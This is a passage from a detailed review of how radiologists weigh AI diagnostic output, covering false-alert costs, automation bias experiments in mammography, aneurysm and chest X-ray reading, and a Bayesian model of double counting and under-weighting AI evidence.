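- streaks from dense material: 4
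- lymph nodes: 2
- poor image quality: 2
- other lung conditions: 6

Branching vessels were also the most common source of false marks in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Of 16 false marks, nine were at the forks of small arteries, three were on veins, three came from breathing or blood flow, and one was a lymph node. All 50 patients had a PE, so every false mark was on a scan that warranted an alert, and the study doesn't measure how often the software would flag a patient without a clot.

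Older software made many more such errors. AuntMinnie's *AI may not be ready to assess for pulmonary embolism* reports on a program that placed an average of 2.25 false marks per scan, 61% of them on soft tissue and 24.1% on veins. Zhang and colleagues' counts work out to about one false mark for every three patients. The newer product described by Song and colleagues outlines the arteries first, which probably explains part of the improvement, though the patients also differed.

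The recent counts probably understate the effect of motion and poor dye filling, because researchers tend to leave out the worst scans. The Siemens prototype measures the brightness of the main lung artery and stops if there is too little dye. This check removed 40 of the first 1,000 scans. Song and colleagues excluded scans with motion artefacts, poor dye filling or metal implants. The review *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* finds that motion and lymph nodes cause most false alerts when software looks for incidental PE on cancer patients' routine scans.

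Poor filling often produces other signs in the image. *Optimal approach to performing and reporting computed tomography angiography*, a European consensus statement, explains that a deep breath can draw blood without dye from the lower body into the heart and on into the lungs. The large vein from the upper body is then bright, while the right side of the heart and parts of the lung arteries are dark. A radiologist who notices this combination will suspect the breath before she suspects a clot, and staff can repeat the scan while the patient holds a shallower breath.

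Some alerts that look false are correct. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT*, software raised seven alerts that disagreed with the original reports, and a review found that three of the seven patients had a clot. In the head injury study, experts disagreed with the final report on three scans, and the software had been right about all three. A radiologist who assumes that every surprising alert was caused by a calcium deposit or branching vessel will eventually dismiss a correct one.

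### What a false alarm costs

The most direct effect of false alarms is lost time. *Deep learning to detect intracranial hemorrhage in a national teleradiology program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss across 61,704 head CTs in a US practice whose radiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals. The software, CINA, had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%. Because only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, the PPV was 21.1%, with 1,192 correct alerts and 4,464 false ones.

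Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan with a false alert, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for a scan that had neither a bleed nor an alert. Across all the false alerts, the difference adds up to about 77 hours. The alerts may not have caused all of the extra time, because scans with tumours, old surgery or motion blur are more likely to trigger a false alert and would take longer to read anyway.

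Del Gaizo then surveyed 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice who used the same tool (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 2026).

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alerts are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
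| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |

Fewer than a third agreed that the tool identifies most bleeds, although it had flagged about three-quarters of them in the earlier study. Some of the others were neutral. But a radiologist who sees four wrong alerts for every correct one may well come to think the tool is generally inaccurate, as radiologists did at the hospital that withdrew its stroke software.

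Much of the distrust reflected in the 3.1% may be justified, even though it looks extreme. An alert from this tool raises the probability of a bleed from 2.7% to about 21%, and the probability is below 21% if a competent radiologist has already looked and found nothing. It makes sense for her to look again at the flagged area and then trust her own judgement. Her distrust becomes automation neglect only if she skips the second look, and the survey had no question about that.

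Second-guessing causes problems even when the radiologist reaches the right answer. Respondents wrote of unnecessary consultations, and seven complained that the output arrived late or not at all. An alert that appears after the radiologist has dictated her report forces her to reopen a finished case. It also leaves a record of a disagreement, and one respondent feared that it "could potentially 'frame' me" if the alert proved right.

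### Alert fatigue, and what a survey can't show

Alert fatigue can set in when there are too many alerts to give each one proper attention, or when there are few but people learn from experience that most are wrong and start to discount them all. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, counted 13,569 ICH alerts on 332,809 head CTs at 37 US practices, or about one for every 25 scans. That number is not overwhelming, but radiologists may still stop taking the alerts seriously if most are false.

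The risk also depends on who receives the alert. Specialists who get it before anyone has read the scan can't dismiss it as quickly as a radiologist looking at the images. Talon, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Single-center outcomes of artificial intelligence in management of pulmonary embolism*, reviewed 200 PE alerts at a hospital where the software notified the PE response team directly. The radiologists' reports contradicted 143 of them, or 71.5%, so most of the team's notifications were wrong. The paper calls this figure the false positive rate and contrasts it with the 100% specificity in an earlier validation study, but it is the false discovery rate (the share of alerts that were wrong), so the two figures aren't comparable.

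Talon and colleagues warn of notification fatigue, and Antulov and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, but neither study measured it. To measure it, researchers would have to track whether the same people act on correct alerts less often or more slowly as false ones accumulate, because the harm comes from the correct alerts they begin to miss. A fall in their response to all alerts would not be enough, because it is reasonable to give less weight to a source that is usually wrong.

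The survey can't show this either. Only four of the 65 radiologists said they look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing, and Del Gaizo cautions against reading this as a measure of their behaviour. Few professionals like to admit carelessness, even anonymously. They may also not know, since a radiologist who reads a scan after seeing "no bleed detected" never finds out how long she would have searched without that message. Everyone surveyed had the tool, so there was no comparison group without it.

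## How wrong output changes what readers see and decide

Researchers test how AI output changes a radiologist's reading by having her read the same scans with and without it, usually some weeks apart so that she forgets the images. If her answers differ on scans where the AI was wrong, its output is a likely cause.

Automation bias can do harm by two routes: a false alert that she accepts, or a missing alert that makes her search less.

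### How each kind of error could mislead

Suppose the software marks a fork in a lung artery as a clot. The mark draws the radiologist's eyes to a spot she would have passed over, and many harmless spots look slightly odd under close inspection. She may also defer to the software because she believes it is more accurate than she is. Dismissing the mark also takes effort, because she has to find a harmless explanation for it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports that Mehrizi and colleagues found that radiologists who correctly overruled wrong advice took an average of 89 seconds, compared with 79 for all readings.

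When the software marks nothing, the radiologist has no particular spot to check, so any harm comes from a change in how she searches the scan. She may treat the absence of marks as a second opinion that the scan is normal and stop looking sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The entire reduction came from X-rays on which the software found nothing, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds.

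Disease is less likely on scans the software didn't flag, so a radiologist with a long queue has good reason to shift some of her time to other scans. But the software has missed any disease on the unflagged scans, so only her own search can catch it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure.

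### The 2023 experiment with a sham AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying what a mammogram shows, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

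The table combines these results with the readers' experience, as given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
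| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the advice was right, but only about 20% of the time when the advice was wrong. If most of their errors after wrong advice matched the suggested category, they accepted right and wrong suggestions at about the same rate. Over the 40 test mammograms, they would have scored about 62%, less than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced readers would have scored about 71%.

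Inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. They were also much more likely than other readers to follow an AI suggestion that was too high on the scale, so false alarms misled them most.

The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because the 80% came from readings with correct advice rather than no advice. If an unaided novice would have scored 50%, for example, correct advice raised her score by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. The scoring also counts any category other than the correct one as an error, even if it would have led to the same care. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice sways readers, even those with a decade of practice, but it doesn't show how far below their unaided level they fell, because nobody read the mammograms without advice.

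### Screening readers and an eye tracker

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured that unaided level in *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract followed by a full paper in *Radiology*. They also used a commercial product, Lunit, and its real errors. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. Lunit marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer.

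The researchers chose the mammograms so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them. It missed the cancer on 14 and put false prompts on another 14 that showed no cancer. It correctly marked 26 cancers and left six normal mammograms unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. The readers also fixated less often, holding their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Correct output did not change how they fixated. Taib, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attributed the readers' misses to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

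That change in gaze is small, less than one fixation over the median of 25 seconds it took to read a mammogram without prompts. It seems too little to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and decided, because the software had not marked it, that it wasn't suspicious enough to call the woman back. The number of fixations per second doesn't show whether a reader never saw the tumour or saw it and dismissed it, and those two errors would need different remedies.

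Looking at less of the image doesn't necessarily make radiologists less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they separated cancers from normal breasts more accurately overall. Hall (2025) notes that their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. A narrower search is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but it raises the risk of missing a cancer elsewhere. Marks can also widen the search. In a small pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists read for longer and looked at more of the lungs when researchers put boxes around suspected findings on chest X-rays.

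Unexpectedly, readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women when the AI had falsely marked something on the mammogram. On the 14 normal mammograms with false prompts, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers' fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

With AI, the readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had missed and fewer of the healthy women with false prompts. The order of the rounds could explain part of both drops. Every reader did the unaided round first, and they may have become less willing to recall anyone the second time. The drop was larger for the missed cancers (32 points against 18), as automation bias would predict. The study could have ruled out an order effect only if half the readers had started with the AI.

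### False marks on brain aneurysms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, balanced the order of reading with and without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries that can burst, on 20 MR scans. Each radiologist read one set of scans with the AI and the other set without it, then switched at least four weeks later.

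The errors were real mistakes made by a commercial product, mdbrain. It had marked something harmless, such as a loop in an artery, on ten scans, and the other ten had only correct marks. Before the radiologists began, the researchers showed them five correct examples to build their trust and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

| Group (three readers each) | False marks rated "certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI and with it | Follow-up MRI advised for false marks | Mean reading time per scan |
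|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30, then 7 of 30 | 9, then 21 | 228.2 s, then 164.1 s |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30, then 14 of 30 | 7, then 9 | 156.5 s, then 126.2 s |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30, then 19 of 30 | 8, then 6 | 153.5 s, then 117.9 s |

All three groups read faster with the software, but only the residents showed statistically significant changes in their ratings and advice. Most of the ratings that rose were for arteries the same reader had confidently called normal without the AI. The marks therefore mostly raised new suspicions and seldom just settled cases the reader was already unsure about.

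The residents' sensitivity also rose with the software, from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. A reader could therefore reach 100% sensitivity on this set by accepting every mark, so the residents' score is weak evidence of how carefully they looked.

False marks would be common in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for such software, and estimate that about 2% of people have an aneurysm. Out of 1,000 patients, about 18 would get a correct alert and 162 a false one. Residents advised follow-up for 22 of 30 false marks with the software, compared with 10 of 30 without it. At that rate, the software would lead to about 65 more unnecessary follow-up scans per 1,000 patients, unless a senior radiologist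 intervened.

Senior radiologists may not always overrule a mark they doubt. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Nobody can sue over a reading in an experiment, so the neuroradiologists may have overruled marks more freely in the study than they would in their own hospital.

### Why the false prompts misled some readers and not others

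Experience can't fully explain the different results for Kim's residents and Taib's screening readers, although it is the obvious difference between the two groups. Even the very experienced readers in the sham AI experiment gave the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

The content of the prompts is a better clue. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram that the software had marked in three places, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A score of 10% gave a reader who was worried about a spot a reason to worry less. The study counted such a mark as a false positive because its score reached the display threshold, but to the reader it may have been closer to reassurance. If so, the readers who dismissed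 false prompts and the readers who missed unmarked cancers were both, in effect, trusting a low score. The sham AI, by contrast, presented a finished conclusion, a BI-RADS category.

The readers also differed in how suspicious they were without AI. Taib's readers already recalled most of the healthy women in question without it, so false prompts could hardly make them more suspicious. In the aneurysm study, readers without AI had been certain that 56 of the 90 falsely marked spots were harmless, so there were many spots where a mark could raise doubts.

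Other evidence from breast screening suggests that readers do not catch all false recalls by software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either a radiologist or an AI read each mammogram first, and a second reader made the final decision. The AI had a specificity of 71.5%, and the radiologists who read first averaged 84.5%. The second readers corrected much but not all of this difference, and final specificity was 79.5% after an AI and 83.6% after a radiologist. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the estimated number of recalls per 1,000 women was 208 with the AI reading first and 168 with a radiologist.

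Final sensitivity was also lower when the first reader was an AI (85.2%) than when it was a radiologist (90.7%), although the AI and the radiologists were about equally sensitive as first readers. Second readers may be worse at catching an AI's misses than a colleague's. But chance could explain some of the gap, because the estimate of the AI's own sensitivity ranges from 76% to 91%.

Taib and colleagues recommend that makers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. This advice suits experienced screening readers better than residents. The researchers also warn against adding prompts, because mammograms with four or more took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed cancers but add prompts, so makers can follow both recommendations only by building a better detector.

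### Four chest X-ray tools as sold

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead let errors occur at their natural rate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports on their 2026 study of 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays once without AI and once with each of four commercial products, with 14 days between sessions, for a total of about 30,000 patient readings.

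None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, several pairings of a radiologist with a product were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

Overall accuracy could have stayed the same because the software corrected some errors and caused about as many others. False positives increased, as one would expect if readers accepted false marks, and EMJ notes that the researchers raised automation bias as a concern. The extra confidence is also worrying because, with some pairings, the radiologist asked a senior colleague for fewer second opinions, which are one way a hospital catches junior doctors' mistakes.

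Because the study used consecutive patients, its results are a better guide to ordinary work than results from a set in which half the output is wrong. However, each radiologist saw the same X-rays five times, and the two weeks between readings may not have been long enough to forget a memorable one. The study also took its correct answers from the final clinical reports, with CT where available, so some "false positives" may have been real findings that the original radiologist overlooked.

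### What these experiments can show about practice

By planting errors, researchers can show every reader the same mistakes and collect enough of them to study. But they also choose where the mistakes fall. Real software tends to err on particular scans, such as those with narrowed arteries or thickened membrane folds, where the error looks plausible. Readers may reject a planted error on an easy scan more readily than a real one. Some researchers try to keep their errors believable. For example, an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by a single category.

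How often the AI is wrong also matters, because it affects how far readers trust the output. Sánchez points out that being wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30%) is far worse than the record of systems in clinical use. That is debatable for false alerts, because several triage tools in working hospitals were wrong in more than 30% of their alerts. The experiments are much further from practice for missing alerts. In the eye-tracking study, the software flagged nothing on 20 mammograms, and 14 of them contained a cancer, a false omission rate of 70%. The rate in the invented PE example is about 1%.

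Readers can lose trust quickly when the software is often wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed arm and hand X-rays to 94 radiographers (the staff who take the images) and radiography students, with an AI that was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations. The errors were real ones, made by a network that had done well in the laboratory. The output improved accuracy in most comparisons but not when the AI was wrong, and participants' trust in it fell during the study, even though each saw only three examinations. A radiologist who has seen a program be right about hundreds of negative scans in a row will probably trust its next result more than any reader in these experiments did. The experiments could therefore understate how often a missing alert misleads radiologists, but they could also overstate it, because in a research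 reading no patient is waiting and mistakes have no consequences.

Even a strong effect on the scans where the software is wrong can be small across all patients. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 women at screening have cancer and that the software misses 16% of those cancers, as the AI in the double-reading study did. That is about one missed cancer per 1,000 women. If the software's error lowers the reader's chance of finding that cancer from 71% to 39%, readers miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The net gain of 1.4 could include a loss of 0.3, which would fall on women whose cancers a reader working alone might have found.

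The experiments had few readers, which limits what we can conclude about the effect of experience. Kim and colleagues' 30 ratings per group come from three people reading ten scans each, so one unusually cautious neuroradiologist could have hidden an effect in the other two. The sham AI experiment had only five very experienced readers. These studies support the conclusion that false alerts mislead novices more easily, but they do not show that specialists are safe.

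None of these studies tested alerts for PE, LVO or ICH. A screening reader expects almost every mammogram to be normal, whereas a doctor orders an emergency scan because the patient has symptoms, which give the radiologist a reason to keep searching when the software has found nothing. Emergency radiologists are also under more time pressure, and the blockages that LVO software misses are often in small branches, where radiologists are more likely to miss them too.

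## How readers combine the AI's opinion with their own

Wrong AI output can sway a reader, but a reader who never changed her mind would gain nothing when the output was right. To tell whether she gives the output too much or too little weight, researchers need to know how much weight she should give it. They can work this out with probability theory if they treat her own reading and the AI's output as two pieces of evidence about the same patient.

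### The rule for joining two readings

A radiologist's own suspicion multiplies the odds of disease by a factor, just as an alert does. The correct rule for using both is:

odds after both = prior odds × factor for her finding × factor for the AI's output, given her finding

Suppose 10% of scanned patients have a pulmonary embolism, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees something suspicious, which multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI also flags the scan, and its alert alone would multiply the prior odds by 4. If the two findings are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 9, or 64%.

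Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, among patients without a clot, the AI is no more likely to flag the scans that worry the radiologist than the ones that don't, and that the same is true among patients with a clot. But she and the AI work from the same image, and an artery blurred by breathing can mislead them both. If, because of this overlap, the two findings together multiply the odds of a clot by only 5, the probability is 36%. Her own finding accounts for a factor of 4, so the alert multiplies the odds by only a further 1.25.

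To see this in patients, suppose that she and the AI each find 80% of the scans with a clot suspicious and 20% of the scans without one, which gives each a factor of 4. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a clot, the results could be:

| | Clot | No clot | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both suspicious, if independent | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Both suspicious, with overlap | 75 | 135 | 36% |
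| Neither suspicious, if independent | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |
| Neither suspicious, with overlap | 15 | 675 | 2.2% |

The radiologist's errors overlap with the AI's, which matters mainly because the two share 135 false alarms instead of the 36 expected if their errors were independent. The overlap also means that, after two negative readings, the risk of a clot is three times the 0.7% a radiologist would estimate by treating the readings as independent.

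### Two errors in one equation

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this rule to describe what radiologists actually do. Their equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(factor for the AI's output) + d × log(odds without the AI)

The radiologist gives weight d to her odds without the AI, which already include the prior and her own reading, and weight b to the AI's evidence. When b is 1 she applies the AI's full factor, when it is 0.5 she applies the factor's square root, and when it is 0 she ignores the AI. A radiologist who follows the correct rule has b = d = 1 and uses the AI's factor given what she has already seen.

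In this model, automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. When b is larger than d, the paper calls it automation bias, meaning a general tilt towards the AI, though the term usually means following a particular output that is wrong. The other error in the model occurs when the radiologist uses the AI's factor as if she had never looked at the image herself. The paper calls this "signal dependence neglect", and it amounts to counting the shared evidence twice, as in the 64% above.

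If a radiologist gives her own reading full weight, automation neglect alone can waste the AI's help but can't make her decisions worse on average. Suppose she recommends follow-up when her estimated probability is above a threshold, and the AI's output moves her estimate across that threshold. The correct update would have moved it further in the same direction, so every decision she changes is one that the correct update would also have changed. Double counting can make her decisions worse on average, because it can move her estimate too far or in the wrong direction.

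Double counting can do harm even when the AI gives only a moderate probability. Suppose a finding is present on 15% of X-rays. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. If she treats the AI's figure, which is twice the base rate, as new evidence, her odds rise by a factor of about 2.4 and her probability becomes 51%. But if the AI has detected nothing she hadn't already seen, she should stay at 30%.

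### The experiment with 227 radiologists

To find out which errors radiologists make, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 of them read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each possible finding from the image alone.

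The experiment had a two-by-two design in which radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the central chest.

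The researchers ran three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Only the last two versions show how a radiologist's view of the same patient changed, so the estimates of b and d come from the 68 radiologists in those versions.

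Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years of experience. They read every X-ray with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, it gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's output would have raised this to 88%.

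Seeing the AI's output had no detectable effect on the radiologists' accuracy. Without the AI or the patient's history, their probabilities were off by 0.226 on average. For comparison, a reader who gives a 70% probability to a finding that is present is off by 0.30. The AI changed the average error by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, while the history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's output did bring the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to its own, so they hadn't simply ignored it.

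Gains and losses cancelled out on average. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was between 20% and 60%. The AI rarely gave very high probabilities, so the evidence that confident output helps comes mainly from cases where it was confident that a finding was absent.

The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. This result is less secure because the researchers grouped cases by the unaided reading, which varies somewhat by chance. A radiologist who reports a probability near zero will tend to report a higher one on a second reading even without AI, which could produce part of this pattern. Grouping cases by the AI's probability avoids the problem.

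### What the weights were

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed to know what a perfect reasoner would conclude from each radiologist's reading and the AI's output together. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the reading and the output, then compared its predictions with what the radiologists reported. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays to correct for chance variation.

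In the version that fitted best, the radiologists gave their own judgement nearly its full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight (b = 0.26). They also double counted, treating the AI's evidence as independent of what they had seen. Versions without double counting fitted much worse and couldn't explain why uncertain output did harm.

A further check sorted the readings by what double counting would do to them, before any under-weighting of the AI.

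| Update if the reader treats the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

AI output reduced errors a good deal in a quarter of the readings and increased them slightly in the rest. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, so the average effect was close to zero.

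The two errors can also partly offset each other. In the PE example, a radiologist with the estimated weights would reach 41%, which is much closer to the correct 36% than the 64% she would reach if she gave the alert full weight and still counted the overlap twice. The theoretical paper *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds more generally that where weak AI makes a double-counting reader worse, trusting it less than its accuracy warrants can improve her decisions.

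Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. The theoretical paper recommends training AI to predict what people miss, because readers will double-count less evidence if the AI's output overlaps less with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to both.

### How well the result holds up

The algorithm dates from 2019, and the paper first appeared in 2023. A better AI could change the result, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula that shows how. It assumes a reader who gives the AI full weight but ignores the overlap. Let R be the precision of her own judgement, including the prior, A the precision of the AI, and λ the overlap between them, where 0 means none. Her average squared error is then:

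1/(R + A) + 2λA/(R + A)²

Without the AI, it is 1/R. The AI therefore makes her worse whenever A is less than (2λ − 1) × R. With an overlap of 0.9, the AI has to be more than 80% as precise as she is to help her. At the same overlap, if the prior adds nothing, the AI alone does better than the pair once it is about 7% more precise than she is. As AI improved, its assistance would first become useful, and then, if the overlap stayed high, the reader's contribution would become harmful. Actual radiologists give the AI less than full weight, so these cut-offs don't apply to them directly.

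None of the four newer commercial chest X-ray tools in the Munich study consistently made radiologists more accurate. The study didn't estimate how much weight readers gave the AI's output, so it can't show whether double counting was the reason.

The readers' inexperience with the algorithm may also matter. About 60% of them had worked with radiology AI before, but this tool was probably new to nearly all of them. They saw 50 sample X-rays with its output before they began, which is far less practice than months of daily use would give. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or experience would improve how readers weight the AI's opinion against their own. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the X-rays.

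Radiologists don't normally state probabilities. They write reports with phrases such as "possible pneumonia", and one reader's 20% may mean the same as another's 35%. The harm from uncertain AI output doesn't depend on the probability slider, since it also appeared in the yes-or-no decisions about follow-up. The weights depend more on how radiologists use the scale. When the researchers converted each radiologist's unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The gap that defines automation neglect almost disappeared, though double counting still fitted best. Changing the statistical method made little difference. In the November 2025 revision of the working paper, first issued as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), another method gave weights of 0.26 and 0.87. The evidence for double counting is therefore stronger than the evidence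 that radiologists undervalue the AI relative to themselves.

The choice of reference standard affects the AI's rank too. When the researchers replaced the panel with the average reading of the other participants, the AI beat only 43–48% of the radiologists. A standard built from participants' readings may favour participants, just as the panel may favour readers trained like its members. But if the AI was no better than a typical reader, giving it little weight was less of a mistake. The AI's help had at most a small average benefit under any of the standards, with effects ranging from a 3% reduction in error to a 9% increase.

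The 4% gain from seeing the clinical history is uncertain. The panel that set the standard had also seen the history, so seeing it may have helped participants agree with the panel. When answers were instead compared with those of participants who had read only the X-ray, the history brought no improvement. The gain therefore partly reflects the choice of standard, though the benefit may still be real, since a cough or a fever can properly change a diagnosis.

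*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists with a different measure. It converted each probability to a yes or a no and counted how often these answers matched the panel's across 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. This measure is blunt because most of the findings were rare, so a reader who always answered "absent" would also have scored well. More usefully, the paper found that among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more, and that among equally accurate radiologists, those who judged their own accuracy better gained more. Both are associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge themselves better would help.

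### Under-weighted on average, misleading in particular cases

Wrong AI output can mislead radiologists even if they give the AI too little weight. The value of b describes the average influence of the AI's evidence, and even a weak influence can change a close decision.

The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false positive as half as bad as a missed finding. For her, follow-up is worthwhile once the odds of a finding exceed 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Suppose she puts the probability at 25% and would not recommend follow-up. The AI then raises a false alert that would multiply the odds by 20 if she gave it full weight. Under the estimated weights, she uses only about a quarter of the AI's evidence, but she still moves to 45% and recommends follow-up for a healthy patient. With full weight, she would have moved to 87%.

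Some studies look only at cases where the AI was wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when the AI was inaccurate, clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time after seeing its output. A study like this can show that wrong output does harm, but not whether clinicians also ignored good output in other cases.

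The weight readers give the AI also varies between people and between cases. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI, though the group did not improve overall. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they think it is accurate and less when they are confident in their own first view.

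This would explain why the least experienced readers in the sham AI experiment were so easy to mislead, since they rated the AI far above themselves. It also fits the survey of teleradiologists, very few of whom trusted their brain-bleed software over their own first impression. A department could have both kinds of reader, and their errors would partly cancel out in the department's average.

### Measuring reliance in both directions

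The simplest measure of reliance is how often the reader's final answer agrees with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that this is misleading, because two readers of the same image often agree without either influencing the other. Counting how often the reader changes her answer after seeing the AI's is better, but it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

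Two measures avoid both problems because they include only cases where the radiologist's first answer differs from the AI's output and one of the two is right.

| First answer | AI's output | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She accepted correct output |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She rejected correct output |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She kept her correct answer |
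| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She gave up her correct answer |

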